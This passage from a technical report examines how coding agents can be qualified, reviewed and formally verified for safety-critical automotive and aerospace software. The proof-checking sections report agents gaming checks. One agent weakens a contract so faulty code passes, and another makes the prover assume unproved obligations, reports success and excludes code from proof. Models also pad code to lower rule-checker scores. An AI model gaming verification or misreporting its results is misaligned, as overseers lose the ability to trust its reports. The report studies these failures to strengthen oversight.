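Validation is the most promising way to qualify a language model because it tests what the tool does. The team runs the tool on test cases and shows that the relevant errors either do not occur or are detected. For a C compiler, the language standard defines which programs are valid and what they should do. A coding agent accepts any request in ordinary language, including vague and contradictory ones, so no test suite can cover its inputs in the same way. Language models also usually choose each piece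 of text by sampling from several likely options, so the same request can produce a correct function on one run and a faulty one on the next. One pass through a test suite therefore shows only one possible set of answers, and the team can only estimate how often the agent goes wrong.

### How many clean tasks are enough?

Suppose the agent makes an error on each task with probability *p*. The probability that it completes *n* independent tasks without any error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

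(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the bound:

p ≈ 3/n

| Tasks completed without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tasks without an error. If one error occurs, the total rises to about 47,000. At ten minutes of expert checking per task, 30,000 tasks take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one engineer's work. The team would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed, unless it could show that the old results still applied.

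The tasks must also represent the real work. Error-free results on small range checks give no bound on the error rate for code that coordinates several processors. Similarly, 30,000 variations on the same few templates do not count as 30,000 independent tasks, because the agent tends to get all the variations of a template right or all of them wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and the team needs 60,000 tasks.

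None of the standards discussed here sets an error rate at which a tool counts as qualified. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still have a 63% chance of making at least one error in a project of 10,000 tasks. An error rate also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, and a disabled brake check can have far worse consequences than a misspelt log message.

A fast automatic checker would make the trial practical. But if the checker caught every error, the team could run it on each piece of code the agent wrote and would not need to qualify the agent. A team could also restrict the agent to one narrow task, such as writing range checks from a fixed form, so that the test cases covered its inputs well. But a conventional code generator could probably do that job and would be easier to qualify. Statistical validation is therefore most useful for comparing models or for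 noticing that an update has made an agent worse. A few hundred tasks can reveal a large drop in quality but cannot establish a very low error rate.

### Guidance written for AI tools

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, defines two classes of AI that engineers use only during development. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), reproduces the report's text unchanged. Usage Level B1 applies where "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology is possible", and B2 where it is not. Validas instead interprets B1 as covering AI that influences code or tests entering the product, and B2 as covering AI that only assists engineers.

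The two readings can classify the same tool differently. The engine-speed function decides by itself whether to raise an error, so under the literal wording any AI tool used in its development is at B1, even one that only suggests review comments. Validas would put that review tool at B2. A coding agent that writes the function is at B1 under either reading.

TR 5469 combines the usage level with a technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps, and Class III had no known sufficient methods when the report was published. TR 5469 suggests that deep learning models, which include language models, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. Its example table has identical entries for B1 and B2, so the choice between them does not by itself determine how much evidence a team needs.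 TR 5469 presents the whole scheme only as an example.

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is meant to contain requirements. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project entry from DIN, the German standards body, the draft first part covers AI used to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions", while TR 5469 mentions only design and development. ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft includes an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until the final text is available, a manufacturer can use the draft to prepare its arguments but should not expect an assessor to accept them on that basis.

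EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) highlights new guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent during operation. These additions mainly concern AI in service, so the September paper's rule on verified output is more directly useful to a team choosing a coding agent.

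*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the engineering society SAE, uses a different classification, sorting uses of language models in safety engineering by impact, autonomy and observability. Thomas and Wagner call this the IAO taxonomy in a longer version of the talk. Impact and observability roughly correspond to tool impact and error detection in ISO 26262. The standard has no separate rating for autonomy, which matters for agents. An assistant that suggests one line and an agent that changes forty files overnight may both be TI2, but the agent leaves far more to check. Thomas and Wagner also consider the psychology of trust, and warn against both over-reliance on these tools and unjustified rejection of them.

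### When the model stays unqualified

For now, most teams will find it more practical to leave the model unqualified and check its output. Slotosch (2025), a co-founder of Validas, takes this approach nearly to its limit in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*. The paper proposes a chain of AI tools that design the architecture, write code and tests, and carry out reviews under ISO 26262. Conventional measures such as static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and code coverage check the results, leaving only a few human interventions.

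Slotosch describes the proposal as mainly theoretical, without practical experience behind it. Its weak point is that those conventional measures may not justify a TD1 rating. Full coverage does not reveal fault A, as the three tests in the DO-178C example showed, and static analysis cannot find fault B unless somebody has recorded the sensor's units in a form it can use. Human review can catch some faults that these methods miss, but reviewers also miss faults, especially when they have a lot of code to read.

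The checking tools may also need qualification. An analyser that replaces a manual review in a Level A project can miss an error, so it needs at least TQL-5. Validas also advises teams to qualify the checkers they rely on. Qualifying a checker is usually more realistic than qualifying the agent, because a checker has a narrower job, but it still takes work. ESBMC, a program that searches C code for violations of stated properties, has won 43 awards at international competitions, but the paper *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) lists compliance with safety standards among the tool's open challenges.

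The share of functions that remain faulty after checking is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of faults the checks miss. If the agent gets one function in ten wrong and the team wants no more than one in 10,000 to remain faulty, the checks can miss at most one fault in 1,000. Two checks that each miss one fault in 100 would meet that target if they failed independently. If they missed the same faults, one function in 1,000 would remain faulty, which is ten times the team's limit.

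## Human approval and review during development

A team that does not qualify its coding agent needs another way to catch the agent's mistakes, usually a person who approves or rejects the work. This can happen at five points: when the team settles the requirements, when the agent proposes a plan, when the agent changes a file, when the team merges the change into the main version, and when the company releases the product. Almost everything can still change at the requirements stage, but there is no code to inspect yet, and by release there is plenty of code but it is expensive to change.

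### The five decisions

| Decision | What the person sees | What they can still alter | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A written brief with acceptance criteria | Everything, including whether to build the function | An approved requirement with a version number |
| Plan | The agent's proposed steps and the files it expects to edit | The design, the scope and the order of work | The approved plan, if the team saves it |
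| Each change | The added and deleted lines | This piece of code | A log of acceptances, if the tool keeps one |
| Merge | The whole change, with test results and comments | The code and its tests, at the cost of a delay | A named approval and the review discussion |
| Release | Test reports and open problems, seldom the code | Whether and under what limits to release | A signature tied to an exact version |

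Requirements for an agent often pile up in a long chat, mixed with abandoned ideas. *Agentic Agile-V* (Koch, 2026) proposes that the team turn the chat into a short brief, and that a person review it, before the agent edits anything. The brief states the aim, the limits of the task and the tests the result must pass. For embedded software, it also includes hardware facts such as operating modes, register behaviour and timing limits. In the engine-speed example, the brief would have to include the sensor's unit and the modes in which the engine may stand still. Writing these down gives an engineer a fair chance of noticing fault B (the wrong units) and fault C (the forgotten stop-start system).

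Experienced developers put a lot of effort into the plan an agent will follow. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers working with agents and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. ("Vibe coding" means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully.) Eleven of the 13 controlled the design by writing the plan themselves or revising the agent's draft. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

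Code can be wrong even when a human has approved the plan for it. "Accept speeds from 800 to 6000 rpm" is a sound step, but an agent can still implement it as `rpm >= 6000`, which is fault A. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and assume that code is correct once it passes its unit tests.

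Decisions on single changes are the most frequent and the easiest to make carelessly. Many agents ask for permission repeatedly during a task, which leads to what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Of the developers Huang and colleagues observed, nine worked in their own field and read every change. Three worked on unfamiliar tasks and watched the agent's decisions and the program's behaviour, but did not necessarily read the code. In a cyber-physical system, this approach would miss any fault that did not appear while the developer was watching the program run.

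Most teams merge code through a pull request, a page that shows a proposed change with its test results and the reviewers' comments. Auditors can also use this page as a record of the review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a newer tool, Delta, in which developers review and integrate changes inside their conversation with the agent. Any pull request in this workflow does not record the review, so a team that needs certification evidence would have to save the conversation or record the decision elsewhere.

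Whoever signs the release relies on earlier decisions. Koch proposes matching the evidence to four levels of risk, but the scheme has not been trialled. A throwaway prototype at R0 needs only a quick test, and review is optional. Safety-related behaviour belongs at R3, which requires traceable requirements, independent tests, an explicit sign-off, and simulation, proof or hardware tests, as appropriate.

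### The AUMOVIO study

In October 2026, Zinovyeva and colleagues, from AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, described a coding assistant for automotive C and C++ that has three tools. `generate` writes a function from its signature, documentation and linked requirements, `edit` revises existing code, and `verify` lets developers check code against sets of coding and architecture rules.

The agent can call all three tools, and developers can also run `verify` themselves, at any time and on any code. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote a function is poorly suited to judge whether the function needs scrutiny, and that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". Developers can therefore control when a check happens, but running it themselves doesn't expand what it can find, because the agent works with the same rules.

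To compare models, the researchers collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code and held back 822 of them, 574 in C and 248 in C++. Each model wrote its own version of these 822 functions. Some models received the project's information only in the prompt, while others were also fine-tuned (trained further) on AUMOVIO's code. Automatic checkers counted rule violations in the generated code and in the engineers' original versions.

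| Source of the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules | Seconds per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 110 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 | 94 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt only | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 29 |
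| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt only | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 15 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 | – |

The figures are average violations per function. In C, every model had fewer violations than the engineers of both the coding and architecture rules. In C++, the engineers had the fewest coding violations, and only one model had fewer architecture violations than they did. The models tested are now well behind the best available, but how the checkers produced these scores matters more than the ranking.

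### Why the generated C code scored better

The checkers search the text of a function for patterns, and many of the C rules favor defensive code inside that function. The engine-speed function receives a pointer, the memory address of the sensor data. Using a null pointer, which refers to nothing, can crash the program. A language model typically begins the function with a null check. An engineer may omit the check, knowing that the calling code has already made it. Neither version will use a null pointer, but the checker examines only the one function and counts a violation in the engineer's code.

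The models also had the scoring rules in their prompts, so they could lower their counts by adding the expected constructs everywhere, whether or not these made the code safer. Redundant checks are a drawback in embedded software because the extra branches take up memory and make the code's running time harder to analyze. The models' advantage on coding rules disappeared in C++, where the rules give more weight to the project's own conventions, which the engineers follow routinely.

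None of this measures whether the code works, and Zinovyeva and colleagues did not report whether the generated functions compiled, passed unit tests or met their requirements. A version of the engine-speed check with fault A would get the same score as the correct version, because a rule about null pointers does not check whether 6000 rpm is allowed. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend such checkers as a quick filter before a developer commits code, and established analysis tools for production.

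### What AUMOVIO's developers made of it

Nine of the company's developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own production work for two weeks and then answered a survey. On average, they rated the experience 3.89 out of 5, their willingness to recommend the assistant 4.00 out of 5, and productivity 4.67 out of 7. Eight found the assistant easy to integrate. Five called its reasoning accurate and four were neutral. Four developers used it daily and four only rarely.

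Six of the eight people who stated a preference favoured the prompt-only version. Those six may have preferred the shorter wait, since this version included the models that answered in 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned models took 85 to 94 seconds.

In the survey by Zinovyeva and colleagues, `verify` got four of ten selections and the other two tools got three each, so it led by only one vote, though they call it the most-used tool. A more informative finding is that developers also ran `verify` on human-written code. Their trust in the output was limited. Only one developer said the generated code always conformed to the rules, while five said it did most of the time, two sometimes and one never. The survey relied entirely on self-reports, and nobody recorded how much of the generated code reached the product or how heavily developers edited it first.

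### How much code a reviewer can read

Agents increase the amount of code that reviewers must check in the same working hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical chief asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI tools accounted for about 90% of pull requests.

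| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

Reviewers still approved around half of all pull requests without comment, and the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before. The company did not revert changes more often, so He and colleagues see no sudden fall in quality. They add that the revert rate misses many defects.

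Other companies report similar pressure. Faros AI, a vendor of developer analytics, compared 22,000 developers' periods of low and high AI use. In the high-use periods, pull requests spent more than five times as long in review, and 31.3% more of them went through without review, according to results quoted in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports survey results that do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a large volume of code. Its interviews suggest that developers often adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

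Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines of code a week by hand and 5,000 with an agent. One reviewer has ten hours a week and can carefully compare 150 lines an hour with their requirements, or 1,500 lines a week. That is enough to review all the handwritten code but only 30% of the code written with the agent. These figures are assumptions, and a team should replace them with its own.

hours needed = lines per week ÷ lines inspected per hour

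| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per week | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Hours of careful review needed | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Share one reviewer can inspect carefully | 100% | 30% |
| Pace needed to finish in ten hours | 100 lines an hour | 500 lines an hour |

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, gave practitioners up to ten minutes to review each file. The files averaged 77 lines, which makes the pace at least 460 lines an hour. Reviewers had no tests, sensor manuals or neighbouring code to consult, and the researchers did not measure how many faults they found. Someone reviewing brake software at that speed is unlikely to be checking each line against a requirement.

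The shortfall can also be measured in faults. If a function averages 25 lines, the agent writes 200 functions a week. If one in ten is faulty, that makes 20 faulty functions. Suppose careful review finds 70% of those it covers. One reviewer gets through 60 functions, six of them faulty, and catches about four, so about 16 faulty functions go on to the next check. Four reviewers could read all 200 and would catch 14 of the 20 faulty ones, but miss the other six.

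The team can add reviewers, slow the agent down or choose what people read. If 1,000 of the 5,000 lines have a high integrity level, one reviewer can review them all in 6.7 hours and spend the remaining time sampling the other lines. This selective review is defensible only if the less critical code cannot interfere with the critical code. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

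### What reviewers notice and whom they trust

Code review was an imperfect way to catch defects even before coding agents came into use. Studies of ordinary review have repeatedly found that most comments concern style, structure and small improvements, and only a minority concern deep logical errors.

Language models can help reviewers find more problems, but not always the serious ones that matter most for safety. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received model-written reviews. They found more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. The reviews had changed where they looked. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the human suggestions,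 but about 40% of its additional suggestions were worthwhile. It was therefore a poor substitute for the human reviewers in the study but a useful addition to them. Newer models may do better on both measures.

The evidence on over-trust is mixed. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Welter and colleagues, in which developers accepted suggestions from an AI assistant with less scrutiny than those from a human partner. Khojah and colleagues found something closer to caution when they tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing Python code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI tool. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer where it was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading.

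Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found some outright prejudice against AI. They asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although language models had written both. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few admitted that they switched because they thought a person had written it. Apart from correctness, participants favoured patches that made it clear how they fixed the flaw. That preference is reasonable, but a model can write a clear explanation of a wrong fix.

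These experiments lasted about an hour, and the participants knew that reviewing was their only task, so the results are weak evidence of how engineers review code after dozens of approvals in a busy week. An engineer who reads a labelled file with suspicion in a laboratory might approve a similar one at work with little scrutiny. The growth in approvals without comments at He and colleagues' company is consistent with this, although a reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the code.

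### Loss of understanding

Agents also make it easy to finish a task without understanding the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so that group wrote most of the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their own code and then extended it without the agent.

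The agent group completed the first task faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions, a large difference by the usual statistical convention. Agent users were no longer clearly ahead when they had to extend the game. They started with better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

How students reviewed the agent's edits was linked to how much they understood. The six who accepted edits automatically by moving on to the next prompt averaged 0.615 out of 1 on the questions, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777. However, the groups were very small, and the file-by-file reviewers already knew more about web programming. Even those reviewers scored below the average of the students who had written their own code. Balepur and colleagues studied students, a web page and an older model, GPT-4.1, so the size of the effect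 may not carry over to an automotive team. The likely cause, that people learn code by working it out, applies to such a team too.

Over years, engineers may lose their skills as well as their knowledge of a particular program. Drawing on research into automation since the 1980s, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less ready they are when it fails. They recommend deliberate pauses before important decisions, rotation of reviewers, training to recognize signs of fatigue, and regular work that maintains engineers' own skills. Their position paper does not test how well these measures work with coding agents.

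A company could also test directly whether engineers understand the code they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of finished work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, development of that part stops until they can. The proposal is for laboratories that build advanced AI, but it would transfer easily to safety-critical software. An auditor could ask the engineer who approved the engine-speed check one question for each of the three example faults: what happens at exactly 6000 rpm, which unit the sensor uses, and what the function does at a red light.

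### The dispute over ending code review

Perhaps people should stop reviewing code if they cannot keep up and their approvals become a formality. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review: finding defects, enforcing standards, spreading knowledge and keeping a team informed. Agents read every change with the same attention at any hour and can consider the project's history and tests along with the edited lines. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working time on review, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

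Monperrus especially criticizes the arrangement most companies have chosen, in which an agent writes code and a person must approve it. Generated code tends to look plausible and pass its tests, so the reviewer has little evidence to judge it by and approves it. Human approval then becomes a bottleneck that provides only the appearance of assurance. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

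The complaint about rubber-stamp approval is strong, and He and colleagues' figures support it. The case for replacing human reviewers with agents is weaker. Much of it rests on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair reported problems in Python projects. Repairing a known problem is different from noticing an unknown one, and Python libraries don't read sensors or control brakes, as some safety-critical software does. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, although a language model's output varies between runs.

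Safety-critical work raises further objections. The manufacturer stays legally responsible for the code whoever or whatever reviewed it, and Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without comprehension as meaningless. Monperrus accepts part of this and keeps human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability. Most of the software in a brake controller or a flight computer falls under that exception, so Monperrus's argument would change less in this field than the paper's title suggests.

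Reviewer independence is also a difficulty. DO-178C lets a suitable tool replace an independent person, so it does not rule out an agent as reviewer. But Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of mistake it tends to make, and suggests requiring several different models to agree.

The remaining objection is that reviewing code against a written requirement is not validation. Monperrus makes an exception here too, for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. A capable agent might well ask whether the car has a stop-start system, and the team should not ignore the question, but someone with authority over the product still has to answer it and decide what the software should do.

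For this kind of software, it makes sense to have agents read everything and to reserve people's limited hours for requirements, plans and code at high integrity levels. A company that does this should disclose which code no person has read, because signing off on all the code would imply that people had checked all of it.

### Which of the example faults a person is likely to find

Fault A, the mistaken `rpm >= 6000`, is visible in a single line, and a reviewer comparing the code with the requirement can see that 6000 should pass. But reviewers easily miss such details, and a boundary test catches this fault more reliably, so looking for it is a poor use of their limited attention.

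The changed lines don't reveal fault B, so a reviewer will find it only by knowing the sensor or looking up its manual. The agent's prompt may even mislead the reviewer. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 practitioners used the prompt in their review, and some of them treated it as the requirement to check against. If the prompt contains "rpm" but doesn't mention the sensor's scale, code with fault B matches it. An engineer who works on the sensor or its wiring is therefore a better reviewer than a second programmer.

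People can contribute most on fault C, which requires knowledge of the car. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 15 developers called agents unsuitable for business logic or work that needs domain knowledge, and only two called them suitable. None said agents could replace human decision-making. These are opinions from 2025, and models have improved since.

Even an expert can miss fault C if they review the work too late. Someone reviewing a pull request sees that the code, tests and requirement all agree, and so has good reason to approve it. The same person reading the brief a week earlier might ask when an engine speed of zero is normal. Correcting the mistake at that stage takes one sentence, and the agent has not yet written code and tests based on it.

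## Automatic checking and proof while code is generated

Many teams run a compiler or a prover inside a coding agent's working loop because these tools can check all of the code after every change, while reviewers can read only part of it. The agent drafts code, a tool checks the draft, and the agent receives the tool's error messages as its next instruction. This repeats until every check passes or the agent reaches a set number of attempts.

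Language models suit this arrangement because a failed attempt does little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense in a proof, since the proof checker rejects it and forces another try. This argument applies only to errors the checker can detect. If the only check is compilation, the resulting code may still do the wrong thing.

### What each check establishes

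The last column of this table follows fault A, the mistaken `rpm >= 6000`.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for fault A |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The code follows the grammar and type rules of its language | Passes |
| Coding rules | The code avoids a list of error-prone constructs | Passes |
| Tests with coverage | The code gives the expected results for the tested inputs, and the tests ran a known share of the code | Passes unless a test uses 6000 |
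| Model checking | A stated property holds in every state the tool explored | Fails, if someone stated the limits as a property |
| Proof | The code meets its specification for every permitted input | Fails, if the specification includes the limits |

Code still needs to be run through a checker even when the model was asked to follow coding rules. Umer (2025) showed this early on in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, by asking five free chatbots for checksum code that complied fully with MISRA C++. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long and had 13 to 67 violations each, or about one for every two lines overall. The most common violation was a silent conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which can turn a small negative value into a huge positive one.

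The violation counts are a poor measure of quality, because a single line of sample data caused 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations, and DeepSeek's program, which had the fewest, did not compile. Umer also ran one iteration of the loop by hand, giving ChatGPT the broken rule and the offending line, and ChatGPT returned a corrected version.

Those models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now outdated. AUMOVIO's 2026 comparison gives newer figures for automotive code, and developers could also run its rule checks themselves.

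Tests can establish more, but it matters where the agent gets its test cases. An engineer at AdaCore, which sells tools for the programming language Ada, had an agent write requirements-based tests for a C++ sensor manager. The tests reached 98% coverage and exposed one or two bugs. However, the agent had also read the code and used it to choose test cases. Tests drawn from the code tend to confirm whatever the code does, including errors such as a wrong `>=`. A team that wants tests based only on requirements has to prevent the agent from reading the code, especially if the same model wrote it.

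### Model checking

A model checker searches all possible inputs, whereas a test tries one at a time. Dantas and colleagues explain how their tool, ESBMC, does this for C. It unrolls the program for a fixed number of steps, *k*, and passes the result, along with the negation of the desired property, to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Any solution is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the program breaks the property. If no solution exists, the property holds for the first *k* steps.

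The engine-speed function has no loop, so a bounded search covers it completely. A controller that runs for hours is harder to check. Suppose it adds one to a 16-bit counter every 10 milliseconds. The counter overflows after 65,536 steps, or about 11 minutes, so a search of 1,000 steps would miss the overflow because it covers only the first ten seconds.

ESBMC can get past this limit with *k*-induction. It tries to prove that the property holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever it holds for *k* steps in a row, it also holds for the next one. If both proofs succeed, the property holds however long the program runs. The second proof often fails for correct code, because the check also covers states the program can never reach. A person or a language model then has to supply a fact that rules those states out.

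A model checker can also work on a simplified description of the code. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise driver-assistance code as a chain of events, then used ordinary software to check the chain against rules about the order of events. They illustrate the method with three deliberately faulty emergency brakes. One accelerates on detecting a pedestrian, one waits for a lidar signal in a car that has only a camera, and one brakes before it has detected anyone. These faults are small and conspicuous. The check also applies only to the summary, so it cannot detect a problem with an event that the language model leaves out.

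### A contract for the engine-speed check

Proof needs a specification that a machine can read. In SPARK, a subset of Ada designed for proof, programmers attach it to a function as a contract. A precondition states what must be true when the program calls the function, and a postcondition states what must be true when the function returns. The requirement for the engine-speed check fits into one postcondition:

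```ada
function Speed_Error (Rpm : Natural) return Boolean
  with Post => Speed_Error'Result = (Rpm < 800 or Rpm > 6000);
```

`Natural` means a whole number from zero upwards, and `Speed_Error'Result` is the value that the function returns. Suppose the agent's code contains fault A:

```ada
return Rpm < 800 or Rpm >= 6000;
```

SPARK's prover, GNATprove, turns the code and the contract into a proof obligation, a statement it must show to be true. Here the two sides must agree for every value of `Rpm`:

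(Rpm < 800 or Rpm ≥ 6000) = (Rpm < 800 or Rpm > 6000)

At 6000 the left side is true and the right side is false, so the proof fails even if nobody thought to test that value. GNATprove reports the postcondition it could not prove, often with a counterexample, which here can only be 6000. The agent then changes `>=` to `>`, which makes the two sides identical.

Fault B, the wrong units, passes this proof because the code and the contract both treat the sensor's quarter-rpm reading as plain rpm and therefore agree. The prover can find the fault only after someone has recorded the unit:

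```ada
type Quarter_Rpm is range 0 .. 65_535;

function Speed_Error (Raw : Quarter_Rpm) return Boolean
  with Post => Speed_Error'Result = (Raw < 3_200 or Raw > 24_000);
```

Code that still compares the reading with 800 and 6000 now fails the proof, and a reading of 8000, which means 2000 rpm, is one of many counterexamples. Because `Quarter_Rpm` is a separate type, the compiler rejects a program that passes a `Quarter_Rpm` value to a function expecting an ordinary number, even before the proof is run. Neither tool can check what the sensor sends, so an engineer has to find that in the manual or measure it.

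Fault C is the failure to account for the stop-start system, and proof can make it worse. The contract requires an error at 0 rpm. If an agent sensibly wrote code that accepted 0 rpm at a red light, GNATprove would reject it, and the loop would lead the agent to restore the false alarm.

### How a proof can pass without correct code

An agent that must produce a proof can weaken the contract instead of fixing the code. If it adds the precondition `Rpm /= 6000`, which forbids calling the function with 6000, the code with fault A passes. GNATprove then checks that each caller respects the precondition, but only if the caller is also SPARK code under proof.

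An impossible assumption makes even a false statement provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. A language model had to express in formal notation the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² = 51, and it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, but they support their warning with outside measurements. In one study, an agent produced formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another, models described real distributed systems in a specification language and scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. When asked to describe one program, Claude largely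 reproduced the textbook specification of the algorithm the program is based on.

Agents may also switch the checker off. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes an agent that could not prove some obligations in an encryption component, so it inserted a command that made GNATprove assume they were true and reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and Philipp banned such commands in the agent's instructions. The agent later excluded code from proof in many places, which had a similar effect. Excluding code is sometimes legitimate, for example around network connections, so Philipp relied on instructions and human review instead of an automatic ban. A simple precaution would be for every build to list its assumptions and exclusions, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them.

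### SPARK in industrial use

Philipp gives the most detailed account of agents writing and proving SPARK code, from an experiment at secunet, a German security company. The agents, which used first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8, wrote nearly all of about 78,000 lines of security software, for which GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations. A human supervisor directed the agents and reviewed the results but wrote none of their code or proofs.

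Supervising the agent took about six hours for one encryption component, while a junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a comparable one. This is a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold after counting review and preparing the agent's instructions, but it is based on a single comparison.

The number of proved obligations is a poor guide to what the proofs cover. GNATprove can show that code reads no uninitialised data, that it cannot fail while running (for example by overflowing or reading past the end of an array), or that it computes the specified result. Philipp's agents proved that the code computes the specified result for standard hash functions, one encryption family and one key-exchange method, where the mathematics is simple enough to model. For every network protocol and every post-quantum scheme, the proofs mainly rule out run-time failures.

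Defects remained in the gap, including one in the SSH component, which sets up secure connections. The agent swapped two fields while deriving the encryption keys. Every obligation passed and the connection opened normally, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The defect resembles fault B because the code was consistent with itself but not with the equipment at the other end. Only a test against an external system revealed it, and the equivalent test for the engine-speed check uses the real sensor.

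Another component always encoded two bits per number, which was right only for its smallest setting. Official test data for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

NVIDIA chose Ada and SPARK for some of the most critical components of its car software, DriveOS, and published the development process with AdaCore for others to use, according to a company announcement in Elektor, *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA*. The announcement does not show how well agents write such components.

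In November 2026, AdaCore presented GNAT Foundry, a product that combines code generation with SPARK proof. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* claims that the product "proves every line". A buyer should ask what it proves about each line, since a proof that the code is free of run-time errors would not detect any of the three example faults.

Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* notes that a team can also execute the contract assertions used for proof while it runs its tests. Running them on the target computer may reveal a wrong assumption or a compiler error that the proof did not cover. The article also reports that most of the time in its AI-assisted proof sessions went into running the prover, not the language model.

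### FORGE, a loop with three verifiers

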